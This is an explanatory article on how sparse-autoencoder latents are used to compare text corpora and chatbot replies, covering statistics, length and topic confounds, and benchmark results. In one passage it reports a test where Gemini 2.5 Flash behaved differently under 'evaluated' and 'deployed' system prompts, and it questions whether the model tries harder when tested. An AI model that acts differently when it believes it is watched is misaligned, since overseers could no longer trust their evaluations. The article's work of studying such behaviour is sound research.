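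Some evidence from classification suggests that recording only whether each latent is active in a text keeps much of the useful information. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) trained simple classifiers on SAE latents reduced to these yes-or-no values. They did better than classifiers trained on word counts or on the model's activations. In some settings, keeping the strength of the 20 or 50 most active latents per token worked better still. Classifying single texts is a different task from comparing corpora, but both depend on whether the latent values preserve the relevant differences.

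A yes-or-no label for each reply misses differences in how much of a property the reply contains. Suppose emojis appear in 95% of A's replies and 94% of B's, but A uses eight per reply and B uses one. The gap for an emoji latent is about 0.01, so the method discards one of the most visible differences between the two chatbots.

*LatentDiff* (2026), which compares collections of images, keeps more of this information. For each latent, it compares the whole distributions of activations in the two collections using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. This could detect the emoji difference if the latent's pooled activation grew with the number of emojis, which would probably require summing the activations instead of taking the maximum. The divergence has no sign, so a separate step must determine which corpus has more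 of the property. It is also harder to explain than a difference between two percentages.

### Stored labels or new ones

The simplest version of the method skips step 6 and uses the stored labels. Jiang and colleagues do this in their tests with known answers, such as the film genres. There they grade the stored labels of the five latents with the largest gaps, without merging.

One of the August results shows how a latent's label can mislead. The team had a model rewrite chatbot replies in an "organized" tone and compared the rewrites with the originals. The first two latents were about questions and answers, but the stored label of the third was "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms". Qt is a software toolkit, and an organized tone shouldn't produce more references to it. In the paper's version of this test, the instruction for the organized tone is to write the reply as a list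 of frequently asked questions. If the August version used a similar instruction, the latent was probably responding to the letter Q in front of each question.

A stored label describes what a latent responded to in the texts Goodfire used for labelling. The same latent can respond to something different in another corpus, or to only part of what the label covers. New labels solve this by using examples from the documents being compared. They also help with a weakness Goodfire found when labelling its earlier SAE. Many of the most influential latents were active on punctuation and special tokens, and the labelling model tended to describe these tokens instead of what the latents represented about the preceding text.

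A label that fits all ten active documents may not fit the next hundred, though. A new label also applies only to the corpora being compared, so the team has to repeat the work for each comparison. Relabeling only 200 latents keeps the work manageable. The other 65,000 or so don't need good labels because the first five steps don't use labels.

### Reading the prompt along with the reply

Jiang and colleagues gave the reader only the chatbots' replies. Kempf and colleagues point out that this can hide what a reply means. "Yes, you should do it" is good advice if the user asked "Should I help my friend?" but terrible advice if the user asked "Should I hurt my friend?" The reader gets the same text in both cases, so the same latents are active.

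Their version runs Llama on the prompt followed by the reply, but takes each latent's maximum activation over the reply's tokens only. These activations can still reflect the prompt, since Llama has already processed it. In the second case, a latent for encouraging violence could be active on the word "Yes".

Leaving out the prompt's tokens matters because both chatbots get the same prompts. A latent for dogs would be active on "How do I train my dog?" whichever chatbot answers, so if prompt tokens counted, the latent would count as present in both corpora for every such prompt. As a made-up example, suppose 30% of the prompts mention dogs. A mentions dogs in every reply to those prompts, B does so in half of them, and neither mentions dogs in any other reply. Counting only the replies gives a gap of 0.15, and counting the prompts as well gives a gap of zero.

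Speeches and film descriptions have no prompt to add, but a similar problem can arise when a document contains text that the researcher doesn't want to compare, such as a quoted email above a reply or a standard legal notice at the end. The researcher can solve it the same way, by having the reader process the whole document and counting latents only on the relevant part.

### More than two corpora

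With three or more corpora, there is no single gap to compute. Jiang and colleagues choose one corpus as the target T and compare it with whichever of the others has the highest firing rate:

g_i = f_i(T) − max(f_i(C₁), …, f_i(C_k))

They used this to look for habits that set one chatbot apart from nine others. Suppose a latent is active in 60% of the target's replies, 58% of one rival's and 10% of each of the other eight rivals' (made-up figures). Comparing the target with the rivals' average, about 15%, would give a gap of 0.45. The team's rule gives a gap of 0.02 (60% minus 58%), so the latent drops out. The rule is meant to find habits unique to the target, and one rival has this habit almost as often.

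The judge's results also compare a chatbot with the one that has the next highest rate. For example, one hypothesis was that Grok-4 politely offers further help, often in its last line. The judge verified that Grok-4's rate was 46.3 percentage points higher than that of GPT-5, which ranked second, so the gap with every other chatbot was at least as large.

The result depends strongly on which models the target is compared with. For example, the team compared GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a group of models that included GPT-5. Any trait shared by the two OpenAI models would be missing from the list, even if no other company's model had it. To find what is typical of OpenAI's models, a user would have to remove GPT-5 from the comparison or combine the two models' replies into one corpus.

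The rule also finds only latents that fire more often for the target than for all the others. To find those that fire less often, one could subtract the target's firing rate from the lowest rate among the rivals. For instance, only this second comparison would pick out a chatbot that almost never apologises.

### A series of models

Sometimes the corpora have a natural order, such as replies from successive versions of a chatbot, and the question is what has been increasing. Jiang and colleagues tried this with five OpenAI models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They collected replies to 1,000 general chat prompts from each and kept only the latents whose firing rate rose at every step:

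f_i(1) < f_i(2) < f_i(3) < f_i(4) < f_i(5)

They then ranked these latents by the gap in firing rate between GPT-5 and GPT-3.5-turbo. The ranking is necessary because a latent's firing rate can rise at every step by chance. Five different numbers in random order have a 1 in 120 chance of being in ascending order, so if the firing rates of all 61,521 labelled latents varied at random, about 500 would pass the test. Most of those would have small gaps, though, and would rank low.

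The team relabelled the top 50 latents using 20 active replies from GPT-5 and 20 silent ones from GPT-3.5-turbo. This gives the labelling model more examples than before. But because the active and silent examples come from different models, the label could describe a general difference between those models that has little to do with the latent. Marking the active tokens reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

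The team took four hypotheses from the new labels and had the judge check them on all five models. Two were about form (hyphenated technical terms and list-like layouts), and two were about content. Each new model gave more nuanced explanations that mention trade-offs or criticisms, and starting with GPT-4.1, the models offered follow-up help tailored to the user's question. The rule can find both gradual and sudden changes because it requires a rise at every step, but the rises can differ in size.

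However, one small dip excludes a latent. A latent with firing rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 49% and 80% (made-up figures) would fail the test despite an obvious upward trend. The problem is worse in a longer series, where a dip somewhere is almost certain. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows SAE latents during training to see how the behaviour of AI agents changes from step to step. For a series like that, measuring how closely a latent's activity follows the step number makes more sense than requiring an unbroken rise. The paper counts latents only in the agents' own output, leaving out the system prompt and tool results, much as Kempf and colleagues leave out the user's prompt.

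A trend may also appear only for certain kinds of prompts, and firing rates over all replies can hide it. Jiang and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of latents, one active in the prompt and one in the reply, that occurred together more and more over the five models. Let P(i) be the share of prompts in which latent i is active, P(j) the share of replies in which latent j is active, and P(i, j) the share of prompt–reply pairs in which both are. Their measure is the normalised pointwise mutual information:

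NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] / (−log P(i, j))

The normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) of two latents is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they only ever occur together. For example, suppose 10% of prompts ask for role-play and 10% of replies contain poetic descriptions. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together in about 1% of cases. If they occur together in 8% of cases instead, the NPMI is about 0.82.

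The team kept pairs whose NPMI rose from model to model and exceeded 0.5, and whose latents were both active in more than 1% of documents. This left about 70 pairs. Largely out of interest, they picked one that linked role-play prompts to poetic descriptions of nature. The second latent's new label was broader and described replies that personify settings and objects. To test this on new data, the team had GPT-4o write 185 role-play prompts and sent them to all five models. According to the judge, the models increasingly personified objects, and GPT-5 did so almost every time.

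## When is a gap in firing rates more than chance or text length?

A latent can fire more often in one corpus than in another even if both come from the same source. Suppose someone randomly splits 2,000 replies from one chatbot into halves, and a latent is active in 1,000 of the replies. In about one split in six, one half has at least 516 of those active replies and the other at most 484. The gap in firing rates is then at least 0.032, which passes the SAE method's cutoff of 0.03.

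### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose a latent has the same true firing rate p in both sources, and each corpus is a random sample of n documents. The observed rate in one corpus then has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variances of two independent rates add up, so the standard error of the gap, which is roughly its typical size when only chance is at work, is

SE = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The table applies this to 1,000 documents per corpus.

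| True firing rate in both | Standard error of the gap | 0.03 in standard errors | Probability of passing by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.022 | 1.3 | 17% |
| 20% | 0.018 | 1.7 | 9% |
| 5% | 0.010 | 3.1 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.0045 | 6.7 | almost 0 |

The fixed cutoff is therefore lax for common latents and strict for rare ones. For instance, it rejects a latent active in 25 documents of one corpus and none of the other, because the gap is only 0.025. If the two sources didn't differ, the probability that all 25 would be in the same corpus is less than one in ten million.

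The 0.03 cutoff is also the same for every corpus size. The coding comparison by Jiang and colleagues had 2,000 replies per corpus, so a gap of 0.03 is 1.9 standard errors for a latent that fires in half the replies. With 200 replies per corpus, it would be 0.6 standard errors.

The usual solution is to divide each gap by its standard error:

z_i = g_i / √(f̄_i(1 − f̄_i)(1/n_A + 1/n_B))

Here f̄_i is the latent's firing rate in both corpora combined. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses similar yes-or-no latents to analyse survey answers and experiments in economics, and recommends this kind of scaling so that common latents don't dominate the findings. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) puts the activations themselves on a common scale, then ranks latents by the difference between two groups of texts.

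A small difference can have a large z if the corpora are big enough. With a million documents per corpus, a gap of 0.003 is over four standard errors even for a latent that fires half the time, but few people would care about it. It makes sense to require both a large z and a gap big enough to matter.

### Sixty thousand comparisons at once

For a single latent, a gap of two standard errors is fairly good evidence, since chance produces one that large only about 5% of the time. But the SAE method examines some 60,000 latents, so chance would produce about 3,000 gaps that large even if no latent really differed. Carlson gives an example with 10,000 latents, 100 of which really differ between two groups. Even if a test at the 5% level finds all 100, it also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so 83% of the latents it flags don't really differ.

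The largest observed gaps also tend to be overestimates, even when the differences are real. Suppose 100 latents vary independently, and each fires in about half of the documents and has a true gap of 0.05. With 1,000 documents per corpus, the largest observed gap will typically be around 0.11. That latent ranks first by chance, and its gap in new documents will probably be close to 0.05.

A judge that reads the same documents can't correct this, since it can detect a wrong label but not an unrepresentative sample. Jiang and colleagues' threshold of one percentage point for a valid hypothesis is also low. For a property found in half of 1,000 unrelated documents per corpus, one point is less than half a standard error, so about a third of hypotheses with no real difference behind them would pass. Their largest findings are much too large to be explained by chance. Grok-4's 46-point lead in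 offering further help is about 20 standard errors.

The simplest standard remedy for these problems is to check the hypotheses on held-out documents, which removes the overestimate and leaves far fewer tests. The Bonferroni correction, a cautious rule, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 60,000 latents, it requires a gap of about 4.9 standard errors, which is 0.11 for a latent that fires in half the documents when each corpus has 1,000. For ten hypotheses, it requires only 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.09 for such a latent even if just 500 documents per corpus are left for checking. Kempf and colleagues hold out data in this way, evaluating their hypotheses on 500 prompts not used to generate them.

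Another remedy is to accept some false findings but limit their share. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts with a p-value for each finding, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if nothing really differs. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kq/m, and keeps the first k findings. On average, at most a share q of the findings it keeps are false. Zhong and colleagues applied it in 2023 with q at 10%. Their system had produced 3,296 findings, and they picked 21 that were relevant and looked likely to hold up. They paid people to check these on held-out documents, and 13 did hold up.

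This guarantee holds when the tests are independent, or depend on each other in certain ways. Latents overlap a lot, so Carlson argues against methods that need such assumptions. A permutation test doesn't need them. The researcher shuffles which documents belong to which corpus, recomputes z for all 60,000 latents, and records the largest value. After 1,000 shuffles, the new cutoff is the value that only 5% of these maximums exceed. Each document keeps all its latents, so latents that fire together in the real data still do after shuffling. The reader model doesn't have to run again, because the script only recounts the stored activations.

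Carlson uses a related method that applies random weights to the documents instead of shuffling. It controls the probability of making k or more false findings, where the researcher chooses a small k, such as 5. This is less strict than trying to avoid every false finding. Carlson also suggests testing the method on groups assigned at random. Any latent it reports as different between these groups is a false finding, so many such reports mean that the error control has failed.

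Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Kempf and colleagues use any of these corrections when they select latents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes a similar omission in SAE research more broadly, where researchers score a latent's label or test its effect on the model's output, but neither check controls the share of false discoveries.

All these calculations assume that documents are independent. If a corpus has a thousand speeches by fifty senators, many speeches share a speaker, and one talkative senator with a favourite phrase can produce a gap between the parties. A permutation test should then shuffle the party labels among senators and keep each senator's speeches together.

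### Pairs of replies to the same prompt

When two chatbots answer the same prompts, the standard error above is usually too large because their replies resemble each other. For example, a prompt about Python tends to activate the same code latents in both replies. Only prompts where a latent fires for one chatbot and not the other contribute to the difference in its firing rates.

Let b be the number of prompts where the latent fires only in A's reply, and c the number where it fires only in B's. The gap is then (b − c)/n, and McNemar's test divides the difference by its standard error:

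z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose a latent fires in about half of 1,000 replies from each chatbot, and in 900 of the 1,000 pairs it fires in both replies or in neither. If it fires only in the first chatbot's reply in 65 of the remaining pairs and only in the second's in 35, the gap in firing rates is 0.03, or 3 standard errors. With unrelated documents, the same gap would be 1.3 standard errors. The cutoff of 0.03 may therefore be less lax for chatbot comparisons than for speeches or film descriptions, depending on how often the paired replies match.

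The same test applies to the judge's verdicts. One of the smallest differences that Jiang and colleagues count as valid is that Gemini 2.5 Pro uses insincere or sarcastic agreement more often than Grok-4, by 1.2 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts, that is a difference of 12 replies. If only Gemini did this on 12 prompts and only Grok did on none, the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.0005). If the counts were 112 and 100, it could easily arise by chance (p is about 0.4). The reported difference is the same in both cases, so a comparison should also report the two counts, b and c.

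### Longer texts activate more latents

A difference in length can produce large gaps that no test for chance will remove, because they show up again in every new sample. Suppose a latent fires on each token with probability p, independently of the other tokens. It stays silent on all n tokens of a document with probability (1 − p)^n, so its firing rate is

f(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In one of the comparisons by Kempf and colleagues, the two models' replies averaged 68 and 496 tokens. A latent with p = 0.001 would be active in 6.6% of texts with 68 tokens and in 39% of texts with 496. The difference in length alone would therefore produce a gap of 0.33, more than ten times the cutoff.

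At these two lengths, every latent that fires on between about one token in 14,000 and one in 20 would pass the cutoff. Rarer latents seldom fire in either corpus, and more common ones fire in nearly every document in both. The Goodfire SAE's average p is about 0.002 (121 out of 65,536), well inside this range. Much smaller differences in length also matter, since with p = 0.003, going from 300 to 330 tokens raises the firing rate by 0.035.

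The effect of text length varies between latents because real latents don't fire independently on each token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that some latents active on a large share of tokens respond to a token's position, such as the start of a sentence or of the whole text, while others stay active over a coherent stretch of text. A latent that fires only at the start of a text fires once per document at any length. If a latent fires in runs of 20 tokens and is active on one token in 1,000 overall, a new run starts about once in 20,000 tokens. It therefore fires in about 2.5% of 496-token texts, compared with 39% if it fired independently on each token.

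The judge doesn't solve this problem either, since a longer reply gives it more text to find the property in. Whether the difference counts as real depends on the question. If chatbot A's replies are seven times as long as B's, A's users may well see a disclaimer in more of their replies. But "A adds more disclaimers" would be a misleading summary if A is no more likely than B to add one in any given paragraph.

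One remedy is length matching, which compares only documents of similar length. It works if the lengths overlap enough. With averages of 68 and 496 tokens, few documents may be left, and those may be unusual. For example, the wordier chatbot's shortest replies could be mostly refusals. Cutting every text to the same number of tokens keeps all the documents but loses the ends of the longer ones, which may include things like offers of further help.

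Another option is the per-token rate, which is the number of active tokens divided by the number of all tokens. This gives p itself, which is the same at both lengths in the example above. However, it creates the opposite error for anything that occurs once per document. If both chatbots open every reply with "Certainly!", the per-token rate is seven times as high for the one with short replies. Calculating both rates takes little compute, and if a latent is more common in the same corpus by both measures, length alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

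A regression can also account for length if document length is one of its control variables. Carlson shows how to regress each latent on group membership and a few controls, then correct for testing thousands of latents. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Kempf and colleagues adjust for length when they select latents.

### When the corpora differ in topic

If code makes up 30% of one corpus and 10% of the other, every latent related to code will show a gap. There may be hundreds of these latents, for things such as brackets, variable names and error messages, and they can take up most of the 200 places on the list. The gaps are real, but they all come from the difference in the share of code, which the researcher may already know about.

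A difference in topics can also reverse the direction of a gap. In this made-up example, a latent for cautious wording fires more often in A than in B for both topics:

| Topic | Share of corpus A | Share of corpus B | Firing rate in A | Firing rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Advice | 20% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 30% | 50% |

A looks 20 points less cautious overall because most of it is code, which contains little cautious wording. This is known as Simpson's paradox. Xu and colleagues cite a real case of misleading composition from political speech, where talk of national parks predicts a politician's party. National parks aren't partisan in themselves, but public land is unevenly spread across the states.

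Researchers comparing chatbots largely avoid this problem by giving both models the same prompts. With speeches or reviews, they can calculate the gap within each topic and average the results, which gives 0.10 in the example above.

Xu and colleagues control for topic when they select latents. Their SAE takes one embedding per document instead of one activation per token. They select latents with LASSO, a regression that predicts which corpus a document comes from while setting most latents' weights to zero. Before running it, they subtract each topic's average from the latents' activations and from the corpus labels, so that only differences within topics remain. They also give more weight to documents from rare topics.

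They tested this on summaries of US bills, where they had planted a known difference within each of several topics and wanted to recover the differences in the social policy topics. When those topics were scarcest in one of the corpora, a language model gave the new method's hypotheses an average score of 0.73 out of 1 for similarity to the right answers, compared with 0.52 for the version without extra weight for rare topics and 0.39 for plain LASSO. The new method had an advantage because it received labels for exactly the three target topics.

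Subtracting averages doesn't help when a difference changes direction between groups. In that case, the team lets each latent have a separate effect in each group. On bills whose topics switched corpora after 2011, this raised the score from 0.48 to 0.60, but the method did no better than plain LASSO in the first test.

Xu and colleagues also tried the weighted method on congressional speeches and on transcripts of maths lessons, comparing teachers who were better or worse at helping students with their mistakes. Plain LASSO picked up language for enforcing discipline, while the weighted method picked up teachers having students explain concepts to one another. Four experts rated the helpfulness of the hypotheses that only one of the methods had found. The average rating was 3.1 out of 5 for the weighted method and 2.5 for plain LASSO. This is weak evidence, because there were only five such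 hypotheses per method.

These adjustments depend on the researcher knowing what to adjust for. Very fine topics leave too few documents in each group, and adjusting for a topic hides any difference in how often each corpus brings it up. The relevant grouping may not be a topic. Zhong and colleagues found that women mention children or family more often than men when describing happy moments, but they point out that women might mention people of any kind more often. One could test this by checking whether the gap remains among moments that mention another person.

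## Does the SAE method find known differences, and larger ones than prompting does?

Jiang and colleagues ran two kinds of test. In the first, they already knew how the corpora differed and checked whether the SAE method found that difference. In the second, they compared chatbots whose differences nobody had listed, and measured how large a difference the judge confirmed for the SAE method and for the two prompting baselines, LLM-S and LLM-C.

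### Genres and tones

Besides the film genres, the tests with known answers use 500 chatbot replies in a plain version and in 13 tones, such as casual, sarcastic and safety-conscious. The method compares the replies in each tone with the plain ones and should identify the tone as the difference.

For each genre or tone, GPT-5 compared the right answer with the labels of the five latents that had the largest gaps. It gave 1 if the two meant the same, 0.5 if they were related and 0 if they were unrelated. One example in its instructions treats relations between political figures and international diplomacy as related, and another treats US history and dinosaurs as unrelated. These are a hit, a near miss and a miss from the tone test:

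| Tone | Label of the latent with the largest gap | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns | 1 |
| Organized | Q/A transition points in educational content | 0.5 |
| Imaginative | Groups gathering to share stories and experiences, especially in atmospheric or mysterious contexts | 0 |

The 0.5 grade looks harsh. The "organized" replies follow an FAQ format, so a label about questions and answers describes them better than "organized" does. Even the label graded as a miss is close, since the "imaginative" instruction asked for elements of fantasy or science fiction. The grade depends on how well a label matches the name of the tone, and that name can describe the texts poorly.

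The SAE method averaged 0.75 on films and 0.80 on tones. GPT-5, the baseline that reads both corpora in one prompt and writes one sentence, averaged 0.90 on films and 0.78 on tones. The gap on tones is too small to be meaningful, because moving one of GPT-5's 13 sentences from "related" to "same" would raise its average by about 0.04, putting it above the SAE method's.

The SAE method therefore recovers known differences, but in this test it was no more accurate than the simplest form of prompting, and on films it was less accurate. GPT-5 had the advantage of writing a sentence to fit the texts, while the SAE method had to use labels that Goodfire had written for other texts. GPT-5 also graded its own answers and may have scored its own wording more favorably. The SAE method had the advantage of submitting five labels per category, while GPT-5 submitted only one sentence.

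Labels further down the list can be better than the first. In the August version of the test, Nick and Lily list the top three for several categories. For crime films, the first label is about film recommendations and plot descriptions, which would fit any genre, while the second is about heists and the third about detectives. But for the "funny" tone, the three labels are about young adults' social activities, flirtation or offensive content, and explaining things in a friendly way, and none mentions humour.

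It isn't clear how the team made the tone texts. In one part of the paper, GPT-4o rewrites existing replies in 13 tones. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash answers 500 prompts under 15 system prompts, one plain and 14 for tones. The August version names a Llama model. The method matters because a fresh answer can change the content, while a rewrite keeps most of it. For example, the safety-conscious system prompt forbids answering harmful questions, so those replies may contain many refusals, which are probably easier to detect than a shift in tone.

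### A smaller reader model

The scores above come from a reader model with 70 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues repeated both tests with Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, and two public SAEs for it, one with about 16,000 latents and the other with about 65,000. Both SAEs recovered some of the known differences, and the larger one did better, but their average scores were notably worse than those of the Llama SAE.

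The number of latents can't be the whole explanation, since the larger Gemma SAE has about as many as the Llama one. The Gemma reader is also much smaller, comes from a different model family and wasn't trained to follow instructions. Its labels come from a different source, the website Neuronpedia. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it doesn't separate the causes.

The smaller Gemma SAE missed the planted combination of Croatian text and many emojis, probably because no label in its small dictionary mentions Croatian or Slavic languages. A prompted model doesn't have this limit, because it can write "Croatian" without a predefined label.

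### Chatbots with unknown differences

For the second kind of test, the team made three sets of comparisons:

1. They compared Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro each with nine other models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, on 1,000 prompts from a collection of real chats.
2. They compared LLaVA-Next with Vicuna-7B on 1,000 prompts from the same collection. LLaVA-Next is a version of Vicuna with further training to handle images, so the comparison can show what this training did to its written replies.
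3. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a one-line system prompt on 2,000 coding problems. The line was either "You are being evaluated" or "You are being deployed in production".

Each method could propose up to ten hypotheses per comparison. The paper lists every hypothesis with a verified difference above one percentage point. When there are nine rivals, the difference is measured against the closest one. The table gives the average listed difference in percentage points, with the number of hypotheses in brackets.

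| Target | SAE method | LLM-S | LLM-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 32.9 (4) | 10.7 (3) | 14.7 (5) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.4 (4) | 7.1 (5) | 16.6 (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1 (2) | 7.6 (1) | 13.1 (1) |
| LLaVA-Next | 5.9 (4) | 3.7 (6) | 3.3 (4) |

The SAE method has the highest average in every row. In the coding comparisons, it averaged 18.6 points for the evaluation notice and 16.0 for the deployment notice, while LLM-S averaged 8.5 and 11.9.

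On the coding tasks, Gemini more often began by restating the problem and worked through it step by step when given the evaluation notice. But the deployment notice also led to more step-by-step explanation, and the team compared both notices with having no system prompt, so the results may not mean that the model tries harder when it believes someone is testing it. Perhaps any short system prompt would have much the same effect. Comparing the two notices directly, or adding a third with neutral content, would help settle this.

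The prompting baselines in these comparisons use Gemini 2.5 Flash and work through the replies prompt by prompt, unlike the single GPT-5 prompt that did so well on films. Working prompt by prompt makes sense for ten chatbots, whose replies wouldn't fit in one prompt. However, the replies of LLaVA-Next and Vicuna total only about 340,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts up to a million. The paper doesn't report the result of putting all of these replies in one prompt.

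### Verification rates and coverage

An average over valid hypotheses leaves out the ones that failed. The verification rate includes them, because it is the share of all a method's hypotheses whose verified difference is above one point. The SAE method had a higher rate than both baselines for all three targets that were compared with nine rivals, and a rate similar to the baselines' in the comparisons of two corpora.

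LLM-C always writes ten hypotheses, one per cluster, so its success rates can be calculated from the table. Five of its ten hypotheses about Grok-4 held up, but only one of ten about Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The SAE method is allowed to stop early and ignore latents with doubtful descriptions. Some of its advantage over LLM-C could come from being allowed to leave things out, and a prompting method could be allowed to do the same.

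There is also a reason to expect prompting to do worse with many rivals, since Gemini notes whatever only the target does in reply to a single prompt. Suppose all ten chatbots independently use an analogy in 5% of their replies. The chance that only the target uses one on a given prompt is 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 3%. Over 1,000 prompts, Gemini would correctly note about 32 times that only the target used an analogy, even though the target uses them no more often than its rivals. A cluster of 32 such notes could easily become a hypothesis, which the judge would then reject.

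The SAE method avoids this because, unlike the two baselines, it counts over the whole corpus before writing anything, and the judge later measures the same kind of gap.

Coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one hypothesis in a list is true of the target's reply and false of the others' replies. When the target was compared with nine others, the SAE method had higher coverage than the baselines. When only two corpora were compared, its coverage was similar or slightly worse. Jiang and colleagues conclude that prompting remains useful for these simpler comparisons, or when cost doesn't matter much.

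A method can find larger differences on average and still have lower coverage, because repeating a hypothesis doesn't increase coverage. If two hypotheses each single out the target on 40% of prompts, together they cover 80% if the prompts are all different, but only 40% if they are the same. For the evaluation notice, two of the six valid SAE hypotheses quote the phrase "The problem asks us to", and a third is about opening a problem statement with "The". LLM-S found nine smaller differences there, on varied topics such as complexity analysis, worked examples and code comments.

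Coverage can be above zero even when there is no difference. If two chatbots each use bullet points in half of their replies, independently, the first will be the only one to use them on a quarter of the prompts. A hypothesis about bullet points could then add as much as 25 points of coverage even though its verified difference is zero. High coverage is good evidence only if the hypotheses also have large verified differences.

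### What the averages hide

The averages suggest that prompting finds much smaller differences. The largest difference that each method found gives another picture:

| Target | SAE method | LLM-S | LLM-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 46.3 | 17.7 | 46.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1 | 16.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.9 | 7.6 | 13.1 |
| LLaVA-Next | 15.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, deployment notice | 18.2 | 16.4 | 17.7 |

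The SAE method and LLM-C both found that Grok-4 tends to end replies by offering further help, and their verified differences are 0.2 points apart. Both found that GPT-OSS-120B uses a lot of tables. LLM-C's averages are lower mainly because it also reported small differences that turned out to be true, which lower an average taken over valid hypotheses. Without its three smallest findings on Grok-4, its average would have risen from 14.7 to 32.0, almost the same as the SAE method's.

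The SAE average for Grok-4 may also count one habit twice. Its top hypothesis, about polite offers of further help, has a difference of 46.3 points, and the next, about asking for more context with phrases like "let me know", has a difference of 45.6. GPT-5 came second on both. When asked a confusing riddle about eggs, Grok-4 ended its reply by inviting the user to give more context so that it could reassess, which seems to fit both hypotheses. If they are one habit, the remaining three differences average 28.7 points.

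For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two hypotheses have differences of 50.9 and 1.2 points, so their average of 26.1 represents neither well.

The larger of these is the best example of the SAE method doing something that prompting didn't. The SAE method found that Gemini begins its replies with a confident or enthusiastic affirmation such as "Of course!" or "Certainly!". LLM-C's output described the same habit more vaguely, as opening with remarks that are conversational, engaging and often reassuring or appreciative. The judge found a difference of 50.9 points for the first wording and only 13.1 for the second. Many chatbots' opening remarks could be called engaging, so the vaguer description probably fits the rival models too. The SAE method has an advantage here because the labelling model is given text with brackets around the exact words on which a latent is active.

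### Hypotheses that bundle several properties

The prompted hypotheses often combine several properties in one sentence. LLM-S also found GPT-OSS-120B's use of tables, but its hypothesis describes a document that makes extensive use of tables, numbered sections and clear headings to organise complex information. This hypothesis had a verified difference of 7.7 points, compared with 34.6 for LLM-C's, which mentions only tables. A judge that applies the LLM-S hypothesis literally must reject a reply that has a table but no headings.

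Suppose chatbot A uses tables in 60% of its replies and chatbot B in 20%, both use headings in 70%, and tables and headings occur independently within each corpus.

| Hypothesis | True of A | True of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses tables | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Uses tables and headings | 42% | 14% | 28 points |
| Uses tables or headings | 88% | 76% | 12 points |

Adding a property that doesn't differ between the chatbots shrinks the difference whether it is joined with "and" or "or", and in this case "or" shrinks it more. LLM-S used "or" in its top hypothesis for Grok-4, which describes a reply that anticipates the user's needs or potential ambiguities, or offers to refine the answer. This includes the closing offers that gave the other two methods 46 points, but the judge confirmed only 17.7 points for LLM-S.

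Most of LLM-C's sentences also begin with "This response consistently", although a judge that reads a single reply can't tell what a chatbot does consistently. One refers to "Model A's self-aware, imaginative" approach, and the judge doesn't know which chatbot Model A is. A better prompt could probably fix these wording problems. One SAE hypothesis bundles several properties too (mathematical symbols, Greek letters and LaTeX notation), but these tend to occur together.

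Part of the measured advantage therefore comes from writing sentences that are easy to check. This is useful, since users also want clear sentences, but it is different from noticing things that a prompted model overlooks.

### Differences that only one method found

Each method found some differences that the others missed. Only the SAE method reported that GPT-OSS-120B's replies contain garbled characters, with a difference of 35.4 points over the next model. This difference is large, but it could come from how the team's software stored unusual characters rather than from the chatbot. Someone would have to check the raw replies to find out.

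Both baselines found that GPT-OSS-120B tends to add a short summary under a heading such as "TL;DR", with differences of 16.6 and 16.8 points. The closest SAE hypothesis, about giving a direct answer first, often after the words "Short answer", has a difference of only 2.6 points.

A smaller difference can be more useful to know about, as the results for LLaVA-Next show. The SAE method's top hypothesis, at 15.9 points, is that LLaVA-Next appeals to common knowledge or makes claims about everyone. LLM-S found that it reasons badly or misreads the problem more often than Vicuna (5.3 points) and makes more serious factual errors (2.3 points). A developer would probably rather know about the errors. Jiang and colleagues describe a general pattern in which SAE hypotheses tend to capture specific features, while prompted ones capture higher-level qualities such as flawed reasoning. These qualities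 are harder to judge, and a language model may miss factual errors, so the true differences could be larger or smaller than those reported.

### Figures that disagree within the paper

The main text of the paper has a short table of the top SAE findings, and some of its numbers don't match the full list in the appendix:

| Finding | Short table | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities | 20 | 45.6 |
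| LLaVA-Next and words like "everybody" or "nobody" | 8.6 | 15.9 |
| Evaluation notice, top two findings | 19 and 18 | 23.4 and 22.3 |

Other numbers match, such as those for Grok-4's offers of further interaction (46 and 46.3) and LLaVA-Next's sarcasm (5 and 5.1). The paper doesn't explain the mismatches. The wording differs between the short table and the full list, so the judge may have checked different sentences about the same latents. For instance, the short table describes the LLaVA-Next finding as nonsensical artefacts and gives the example of a refusal that ends, out of nowhere, with "nobody likes a dirty talker". The full list calls it an appeal to common knowledge, which makes the text sound much more reasonable than it is.

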